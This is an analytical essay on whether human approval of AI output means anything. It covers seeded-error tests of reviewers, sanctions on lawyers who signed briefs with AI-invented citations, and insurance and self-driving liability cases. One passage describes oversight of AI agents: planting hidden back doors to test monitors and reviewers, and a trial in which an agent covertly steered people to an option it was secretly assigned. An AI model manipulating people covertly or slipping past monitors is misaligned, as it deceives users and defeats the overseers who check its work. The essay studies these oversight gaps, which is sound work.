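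A generic check can also give an honest approver false confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. An approver's note that says "ran the tests, all passed" may therefore be true even if those tests could not have found the error.

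Notes can reveal doubts that don't show in the decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, and experts then checked the output. When asked, the experts clearly agreed less with the planted errors, but they changed only 21 per cent of their own ratings in those cases, compared with 17 per cent where the AI was right. The changed ratings alone would have suggested that the experts had barely noticed the errors.

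A missing note does not prove that an approval was nominal. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues of 717 code changes made by AI agents. Of the changes that developers accepted, 5.5 per cent showed no visible interaction, but somebody may still have read them. Making notes compulsory would ensure that every approval had one, but busy approvers might enter anything that let them submit the form.

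### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, someone inserts known mistakes into the stream of outputs and counts how many the reviewer or approver catches. Of the four signs, only this one measures c directly.

American regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons in their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes similar tests for the leading AI companies. In one, testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, in the work of the companies' own AI agents and measure how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. In another, testers would give managers flawed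 proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and measure how many the managers override.

The proposal responds to a real gap. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, after other software has filtered and summarised them. That is 1 in 2,000, though people may be able to read more. Pistillo and colleagues found published tests of the monitoring software, but none of the people who read what it flags. They also cite a trial in which participants chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Good advice might explain a low override rate, but it can't explain this result if the researchers assigned the options without regard to merit.

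*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a seeded test, probably from the same study of 36 people, in which the planted defect made a program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed it in 27.8 per cent of attempts in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second. Some produced evidence that could have exposed the defect but still didn't fix it. A log would have shown that they ran a relevant check, but their failure could be detected only because the defect had been planted.

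Seeded tests can overstate how well people review. People may work harder when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when told to expect more errors, and at a stated error rate of 2 per cent it checked nothing in three cases out of four. If 1 per cent of real outputs are wrong and the tester adds errors to another 5 per cent, the test measures how people work when about 6 per cent are wrong. A company could plant errors permanently to keep people alert, but it couldn't assume they would stay alert after it stopped.

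The planted errors may also differ from real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. Human approvers may have the same weakness. Suppose an approver catches 90 per cent of inserted mistakes but only 20 per cent of omissions. She would score 90 per cent on a test made up only of inserted mistakes, but if half of real errors are omissions, she would catch only 55 per cent of real errors. A drug company that tested its quality staff only with wrong numbers wouldn't learn whether they notice a missing microbe test.

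The tester also has to count false alarms, or an approver could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise. An approver who catches 8 out of 10 could plausibly have a true detection rate between 44 and 97 per cent, while for one who catches 80 out of 100 the range is 71 to 87 per cent. But planting more errors also adds risk, because the company has to remove every one the approver misses before it reaches a patient or customer.

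A bad result on a test with planted errors can be convincing even when the test contains only a few. An approver who normally catches half of all mistakes would miss ten in a row about once in a thousand tests, so someone who misses ten obvious ones almost certainly isn't reading with much care. A good result is harder to apply to a particular approval because it describes the approver's usual work. A lawyer who caught 19 of 20 planted citations last year may not have opened the brief she filed this morning.

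## Who answers when a professional signs without reading?

If a court brief relies on a case that an AI system invented, nobody who signed the brief can have looked the case up. The false citation works like an error planted to test reviewers, but it is accidental, and the person who finds it may be a judge who can impose penalties.

Several lawyers often sign the same brief. Under Rule 11(b), each certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports the brief's arguments, so judges have had to decide what each signature meant.

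### Five names on a Kansas brief

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas examined the conduct of five lawyers one by one. Their client, Lexos, had sued the online retailer Overstock over patents on changing the image of a cursor. Lexos's technical expert left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony.

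Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, wrote most of the response. He asked ChatGPT for helpful cases, and for his second draft he told it to play a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request. He didn't check what it gave him.

The response, filed on 7 July 2025, misstated the law in eleven places. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, didn't exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Judge Robinson had handled herself. Most of the other citations were to real decisions but included invented quotations or holdings. In one of those decisions, the appeals court had actually upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a wrong definition. Some of the inventions also appeared in a second brief.

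Overstock's lawyers exposed the errors, and Lexos asked to file a corrected version with new legal authority. Judge Robinson let it delete the false material but not replace it. Seth had apologised and explained what he did, but the other four had filed no explanation, so in December she ordered all five to account for their conduct under penalty of perjury.

| Lawyer and role | What he knew | Did he read the papers? | Sanction, besides a public admonishment |
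|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel and main author | He had used ChatGPT and told no one | Yes, but he didn't check the citations | $5,000 fine; loses permission to appear in the court; must report himself to disciplinary authorities and file new checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead counsel and head of the Texas firm running the case | Unaware of the AI use | No | $3,000 fine; must introduce checking procedures at his firm and file them |
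| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel at that firm | Unaware of the AI use; understood that Seth was responsible for both papers | No; he worked on another response and was abroad on the filing day | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper, local counsel in Kansas | Unaware of the AI use | Yes, in full, on the day they were due; he checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell, associate at the Texas firm | Unaware of the AI use | He wrote parts of one and made small edits to the other | None |

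Seth offered to take sole responsibility and asked the judge to spare the others. She refused because each man had made his own certification. But Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter similar conduct, and she had to weigh each lawyer's relative fault.

Seth's mother and aunt were dying when he wrote the response. Judge Robinson was sympathetic but pointed out that he could have asked for more time or for help from Kula. She also objected to his claim that he had written about 95 per cent of the brief himself, because ChatGPT had supplied all the legal authority on the actual dispute.

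Joe and Kula received the same fine, though Joe led the case. Neither had read the papers, and neither acknowledged a duty to read them. Both pointed out that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. Cooper had filed the papers himself, but he had read them. He also admitted that he should have checked the citations, and volunteered not to sponsor out-of-state lawyers for a year. Because Cooper differed from Kula in both diligence and remorse, it is impossible to tell how much of the $2,000 difference in their fines was due to his having read the papers.

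Doell's superiors had told him to tidy Seth's draft, not to check the law in it. The judge found that he had broken the rule, but she called his position "untenable" and decided that the admonishment was enough.

### Why good faith and delegation are no defence

None of the five meant to deceive the court, but under Rule 11 a judge asks whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. Kula's ignorance of the AI use therefore didn't excuse him, since he would have found the errors by looking up the cases.

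Not all federal courts apply this standard the same way when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side. Judge Robinson noted that the appeals court covering New York requires a finding of bad faith if the lawyer can no longer correct or withdraw the filing. A lawyer in Kula's position might escape a fine there.

Professionals cannot defend themselves by saying they delegated the checking, because by signing they vouch for their own inquiry. *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), decided by a federal judge in Pennsylvania a week before the Kansas case, shows that a colleague's assurance is a weak defence. Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer defending a website retailer, had a recent law graduate help with a motion and told her to "double confirm" the citations. The graduate, who had used AI research tools, said she had done so, but the motion contained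 at least eight false or misleading citations.

Anderson argued that she had taken reasonable steps. Judge Mark Kearney held that a lawyer can't leave this inquiry to a trusted subordinate. He also criticized how she responded when the errors came to light. Opposing counsel identified one false quotation, and the same day her firm learned that the graduate had secretly used AI in two other cases, but Anderson didn't recheck the motion. After the judge demanded an explanation, she asked the graduate to account for each case, ran the answers through AI detectors and fired her. In her response to the court, Anderson never mentioned reading the cases herself. Kearney fined her $4,000, which she had to pay personally.

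When her local counsel, Jeffrey Goldin, asked the court to admit her, he swore to remain responsible for her filings. He didn't read the case law. "He simply signed his name," Kearney wrote, adding that local counsel "is not a rubber stamp". Goldin had since accepted responsibility, taken a course and studied recent rulings. He paid no fine, and the judge told him only to send the decision and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' association.

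Cooper in Kansas did much the same job, showed similar remorse and paid $1,000. The two judges agreed on what local counsel's signature meant, but a lawyer could not have predicted the penalty from the rule.

These decisions leave open whether informed reliance on another lawyer breaks the rule. Judge Robinson quoted an earlier ruling that "blind" reliance can, which suggests that informed reliance might not. Goldin now requires Anderson's firm to send him each filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, along with every decision it cites. If he reads those decisions, he can fairly rely on her for the research, since he will have checked the result himself.

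### When the supervisor and the firm answer too

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), the Supreme Court required signers to apply their own judgement and held that a court could sanction only the individual signer under Rule 11, not the firm. A 1993 amendment reversed the second holding, so a firm is now jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee unless there are exceptional circumstances. In *Ramirez v. Humala* (2025), a federal court in New York imposed a $1,000 fine jointly on a lawyer and his firm. But judges don't always fine the firm. Judges Robinson and Kearney fined only individuals, and neither explained why.

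State courts have their own rules. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), a New York trial judge separately sanctioned an associate, her supervisor and their firm over a brief that cited two non-existent cases. The associate, Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, was defending the architect in a case about a house that collapsed during building work. She said she had copied another lawyer's brief from the legal database Westlaw without checking it. A different judge had already criticised that brief for citing non-existent cases.

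Judge Linda Kevins doubted that Kiousenterlis had done this without AI, but held that it made no difference. She cited a New York City Bar Association ethics opinion, according to which a lawyer who signs a brief commits to take responsibility for what it contends, but does not claim to have written it. Copying is therefore not automatically deceptive, but the person who copies adopts the original author's mistakes.

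The supervisor, Thomas Fleming, said that nothing he saw in his own review had suggested a problem. Kevins found two failures of supervision. The first concerned the AI version of Westlaw that the firm had recently acquired. Fleming admitted that he didn't "really know how to use any AI stuff", and in her view he couldn't supervise the use of a tool he didn't understand. That reasoning is a little weak if Kiousenterlis did copy the brief by hand, because Fleming could have caught the problem by looking up two cases, without knowing anything about AI.

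The second failure is harder to excuse. Fleming and another senior lawyer helped revise Kiousenterlis's letter to the court when they already knew the other side had complained, so they had every reason to check. The letter apologised for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that some of the cases didn't exist.

Kiousenterlis and Fleming each had to pay $1,000 to a fund that protects clients, and the firm had to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs. Judge Robinson noted that a federal judge can't award such costs when she raises a Rule 11 violation without a request from the other side. Her fines therefore went to the court, and Overstock got nothing for exposing the errors.

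### What firms have to do in advance

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules for lawyers apply to generative AI. Under the passage that the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas quoted, managers must set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow their professional duties when they use AI, including by training them. The opinion also holds that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. It is advice on the association's model rules, so it binds nobody directly, but most states have adopted versions of those rules.

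A ban on AI doesn't meet this standard on its own. Joe's firm had one, but Judge Robinson found that the firm didn't support it with training, enforcement or checking, and it didn't cover co-counsel such as Seth. Seth promised never to use AI for case law again, but she found that inadequate too, because he had broken the rule by using a tool he didn't understand and not checking its output. In New York, Fleming conceded that his firm's AI policy might have a gap because it didn't address copying from other people's briefs.

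Good policies can protect a firm without protecting its lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow filed two motions with five false citations from ChatGPT. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco disqualified three of them from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the licensing authorities. One had used ChatGPT, one had helped with the drafting and one led the practice group, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The judge released the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. But she counted the firm's policies and warnings against the three lawyers because they had ignored them, Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports.

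Manasco doubted that fines still worked. Shipley's *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys* quotes her as writing that "disqualification fits well" because lawyers who make false statements in a case should lose the chance to take part in it.

Judge Manasco released two other lawyers who had signed the motions. According to a chart of earlier decisions in Kevins's ruling, neither had drafted them, and at least one had no supervisory role. Doell and Kula hadn't drafted the false passages in their case either, but Judge Robinson found that they had broken Rule 11. Manasco decided the Alabama case under different law. She held that Rule 11 doesn't apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI. She instead used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, and the chart lists a finding of bad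 faith. A lawyer who signs without reading can break Rule 11 without acting in bad faith.

### The lawyer on the other side

Some judges now also criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side hadn't alerted the court to them. Two months later, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked his opponent's citations, but didn't sanction him because he had cited no false cases himself.

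Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the magazine that sanctions against lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "a slippery slope". He is right that such a lawyer has certified nothing about the opponent's brief. The lawyer is closer to a reviewer, who can object to the document but didn't submit it. Losing a fee award is a reasonable consequence for failing to object, but a fine under Rule 11 would treat the lawyer as if they had certified the brief.

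A lawyer who repeats an opponent's false citation can forfeit the client's right to challenge it on appeal. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer then cited the same cases in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The second lawyer's client appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error, but held that the client had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had submitted the order without checking it.

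### When the signature is a judge's

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew their own decisions. In New Jersey, Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, in an opinion that contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education, in an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law.

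Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against office policy. A law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both said the documents had gone onto the public record before the usual review.

A judge's signature brings an order into force, so the judge is an approver with unusual power. But Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, and people harmed by a ruling can't sue the judge for damages. They can ask the judge to correct it, appeal, or file a misconduct complaint for other judges to decide. Senator Grassley couldn't fine anyone, but he could ask questions and publish the answers, so his committee is a forum in roughly Bovens's sense. Judge Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft and attach printed copies of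 the cited cases.

In their letters, both judges traced the error to a junior. Anderson gave a similar explanation in Pennsylvania and was still fined $4,000. The judges withdrew their decisions within days of learning about the errors, while Anderson left her filing in place until the court confronted her. Even so, judges hold lawyers to a stricter standard than anyone has applied to these two judges.

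### Should every signer pay?

Readers can infer little from a signature if the signer risks nothing by giving it. Five lawyers signed the Kansas briefs, and none of them had checked the citations. If judges punished only the author, the other four could keep signing papers they hadn't read, and a court would learn nothing from their signatures. Judge Robinson thought Joe and Kula could easily have avoided the risk by not signing. If the threat of a fine persuades some lawyers not to sign, the remaining signatures become more reliable even if nobody checks more carefully.

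Critics can reply that courts are punishing people for a formality. Lawyers often list the whole team under a brief out of habit. The Kansas court's docket still showed a sixth lawyer as active counsel for Lexos more than a year after his death. Dividing the work is also sensible, since a client gains little by paying five lawyers to look up the same twenty cases. Kula was doing his share on another motion. In *Reasonable or Overreach?*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) argue more broadly that courts sanctioning false citations should distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes, and they question whether harsh penalties are justified when the substantive harm is typically minimal.

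The harm in Kansas was more than minimal, because deleting the false material left only three of the case citations in Lexos's response to the motion against its expert. The complaint about formality is also weak for Joe and Kula, because apparently nothing required them to sign. It is stronger for Cooper and Doell. The court's local rules require a local lawyer to sign papers from out-of-state counsel, so Cooper could have refused only by leaving his client without a filing on the day it was due. Doell would have had to defy his superiors to refuse.

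The best answer to the duplication problem is probably fewer signatures. One lawyer could check every citation and sign the brief, and colleagues who worked on other parts of the case would not sign it. Courts would still have to hold supervisors to account for how they organised the work, as Kevins did with Fleming, but without pretending that everyone had read the brief.

In some cases, the signer may deserve a heavier penalty than the author. Kearney cites a 2025 California case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT without telling her co-counsel. The judge fined her $3,000 and imposed a larger fine of $10,000 on the co-counsel who signed, because the signing firm normally checked other firms' contributions but had trusted her and skipped the check.

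### Are the sanctions working?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*, written after the Alabama ruling of July 2025, gives the total as at least 234 worldwide. A newspaper report cited in the Kansas decision put it at 509 by November. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Elrod (2026), the chief judge of a federal appeals court, concluded that the problem was "getting worse—not better". She counted 239 American cases involving lawyers in the database on 18 February 2026, leaving out judges and people who represent themselves.

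The totals show that lawyers still file invented citations despite sanctions, but we can't tell from them whether sanctions deter anyone, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI without incident. If the number of AI-assisted briefs tripled while the number of bad ones doubled, the share of bad ones would have fallen by a third. Courts have also become better at spotting invented citations, and decisions come late. Judge Robinson, for example, ruled almost seven months after Lexos filed its briefs.

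In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh was appealing a penalty imposed on a colleague at her firm for suing without a proper investigation. Her brief contained 16 invented quotations and 5 other serious misstatements. The court fined her $2,500, partly because she had given evasive answers about her use of AI. It had earlier considered making lawyers certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that existing rules already required accuracy. Hersh had already signed one certification without checking her brief, so a second would probably not have stopped her.

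Judges give lawyers a strong reason to admit false citations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* compares two federal cases in Oregon. In one, a firm promptly admitted to two false citations and took steps that satisfied the court. In the other, lawyers who had filed 15 false citations and 8 invented quotations didn't explain themselves. The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and dismissed the clients' claims, in part because one client may have helped produce the false material. But this incentive to confess works only after the false brief has reached the court.

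Fines give a co-signer little reason to check a brief before signing. Suppose it takes a co-signer three hours at $300 an hour to read the cases in a colleague's brief, and 1 in 200 such briefs contains an invented citation. Even if courts caught every one and fined each signer $3,000, skipping the check would cost an average of $15 in fines, compared with $900 for doing it. The fine would have to be $180,000 to justify the check by itself. Most of the incentive therefore has to come from embarrassment, disciplinary reports and lost clients.

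A smaller fine is enough to make checking worthwhile if the check is cheaper. Software can look up every citation to see whether the case exists. If that takes five minutes of the co-signer's time, it costs $25, and a $5,000 fine is enough. But this check wouldn't catch invented quotations from real cases, which Elrod observes are now often the problem.

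## Who answers when the approver had no real chance to judge?

Any of the lawyers who signed the Kansas briefs could have looked up the citations. Some approvers have no such chance, because cases arrive too quickly or the screen leaves out information they need. If they are still blamed when the system fails, they are in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation rather than the driver.

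### Operators who took the blame

In March 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but kept the reactor running.

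In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot could no longer work. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots.

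Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong afterwards looks like the pilot's failure. A company can get a similar effect from an approval button. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers should "sign off" on automated lane changes by clicking the turn signal. The click might make a driver look around, but it would count as consent even if the driver hadn't looked.

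Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries and because the technicians had no way of seeing the fault.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often people are blamed this way. She also writes about public blame, not legal liability. By her account, the Air France pilots had enough information to react. They had a chance to save the plane, though a poor one.

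### When nobody deserves the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), starting from the idea that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for how they use it. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm the machines cause.

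A moral crumple zone exists when the wrong person takes the blame, and the remedy is to move the blame to someone who had more control. If nobody deserves the blame, there is a responsibility gap, and victims need some other kind of help, such as an insurance fund.

True responsibility gaps are probably rarer than they look. An approver who receives 400 files a day and has time to read 40 couldn't have caught most of the errors, and the software's developer may not have foreseen any particular one. But whoever gave her 400 files could easily have predicted that she wouldn't read most of them. That person can be at fault even in a responsibility vacuum, where nobody had both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to understand it.

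### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's condition and picks out pairs that Cigna doesn't cover. A doctor then signs the denials.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds. The reported time totals about 100 hours, which leaves little room for careful work on hard cases. It would allow ten minutes each on 600 claims and none on the rest.

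Cigna disputed the report. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the review takes place after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill, however. The 1.2-second figure comes from journalists' reporting, and no court has tested it.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna's doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx is an algorithm matters little here, because the patients' complaint is that no doctor judged their claims.

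Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case on 31 March 2025. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the patients to rewrite them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three of the six patients also lacked standing to complain about PxDx, an issue on which Cigna had submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. The judge let at least some of the plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in plan members' interests and had competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

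Judge Drozd was ruling on a request to dismiss, so he mainly considered whether the allegations would amount to a legal claim if they were true. He made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. InsuranceNewsNet calls the ruling a partial summary judgment, but that would mean the judge had weighed the evidence and decided part of the case.

Two named plaintiffs remain after a third withdrew in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are also giving evidence for a similar case in Connecticut. Both sides asked, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), for a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to represent a wider class. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

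### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for people on Medicare Advantage plans after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, uses data on similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility. In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care.

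They claimed in their complaint that the software was wrong 90 per cent of the time, because patients won more than 90 per cent of appeals. But they also said that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the results of these 20 appeals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials.

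In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group insists that only its medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can deny care, and that they don't rely on nH Predict. The company has about 122 medical directors. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it.

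The coordinators do use nH Predict to help them decide when to review a patient's need for care, though UnitedHealth says they set the dates by their own clinical judgement. Using it this way could matter even if every medical director is careful. Suppose the software predicts 14 days for the woman with the broken hip, so her coordinator schedules a review for day 14. The director who decides whether she still needs daily care may never see the prediction, but it influenced when the question came up.

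Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding who deserved more care.

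The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, including whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board and documents on how it evaluates and disciplines the coordinators and medical directors. This last category could be the most revealing, because the news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Under such a target, staff might be formally allowed to depart from the prediction but unable to do so in practice.

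The order leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show whether the software or naviHealth's other practices caused it.

Magistrate judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In the latest dispute, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid because their premiums were supposed to buy a review they didn't get. UnitedHealth wants to reply that courts can't second-guess rates filed with a regulator,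 and the plaintiffs say it has raised this defence too late. If the overpayment theory succeeds, even a patient whose denial was medically correct might recover some money.

### The Uber test car

Neither insurance lawsuit names an individual doctor as a defendant. But after a fatal crash in 2018, prosecutors charged one employee and not her company.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber also disabled automatic emergency braking, including Volvo's own system, whenever its software was driving. Video showed Vasquez looking down until just before the impact. Police concluded she had been streaming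 a television show on her phone, but her defence said she had only been listening to it.

The day after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms. In 2019 a county prosecutor announced, with little explanation, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

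The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for a badly designed system, which is only partly fair. Unlike a Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim, she could have been watching the road, and the safety board thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber relied on one person's alertness as the last safeguard, and few people can stay alert for hours while a car drives itself.

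The evidence probably explains much of the difference in outcome. A video showed what Vasquez did wrong in the last few seconds. Uber's failures were spread over months and many people, and a prosecutor would have had to prove that they added up to a crime by the company. Uber's settlement with family members meant that their claims never went to a civil trial, where a court could have examined those failures.

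### Which rule reaches whom?

The law can hold the people and firms behind a bad decision responsible in several ways. The table lists the main ones, though details vary by country.

| Who | Rule | What the victim has to show | Weakness if the approver couldn't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Negligence | She didn't take reasonable care | She may have done all she could |
| Supervisor | Negligence | He was careless himself, for example in setting the workload | He may have passed on a target from above |
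| Deploying organisation | Employer's liability | An employee was negligent at work | Fails if no employee was negligent |
| Deploying organisation | Its own duty of care | It staffed or designed the process badly | The proof is in its internal records |
| Deploying organisation | Contract | It promised a human decision and didn't provide one | Works only if it made such a promise |
| Vendor | Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Often excludes purely financial loss |
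| Vendor | Contract | It broke its terms | The terms usually exclude most liability |

Employer's liability is normally the easiest way to hold an organisation liable, because the victim doesn't have to prove that the organisation itself did anything wrong. But it depends on an employee's negligence. If an approver did as well as anyone could in 1.2 seconds, she may not have been negligent, in which case her employer isn't liable on this basis either. The claim therefore gets weaker as working conditions get worse. The victim has to show instead that the organisation failed in a duty of its own. American courts have accepted such claims against hospitals since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a young man lost his leg after staff failed to act on signs that his cast was too tight.

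Htin analyses negligence with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm:

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the approver with 400 files costs £40 an hour and needs 12 minutes to read one, so B is £8. If 5 per cent of files are wrong, she catches 60 per cent of the errors in files she reads, and each error costs someone £1,000, reading a file prevents an expected loss of £30. Somebody should therefore read the files. She can't read 400 of them in a day at any price, but her employer could hire nine more people, so the negligence is the employer's.

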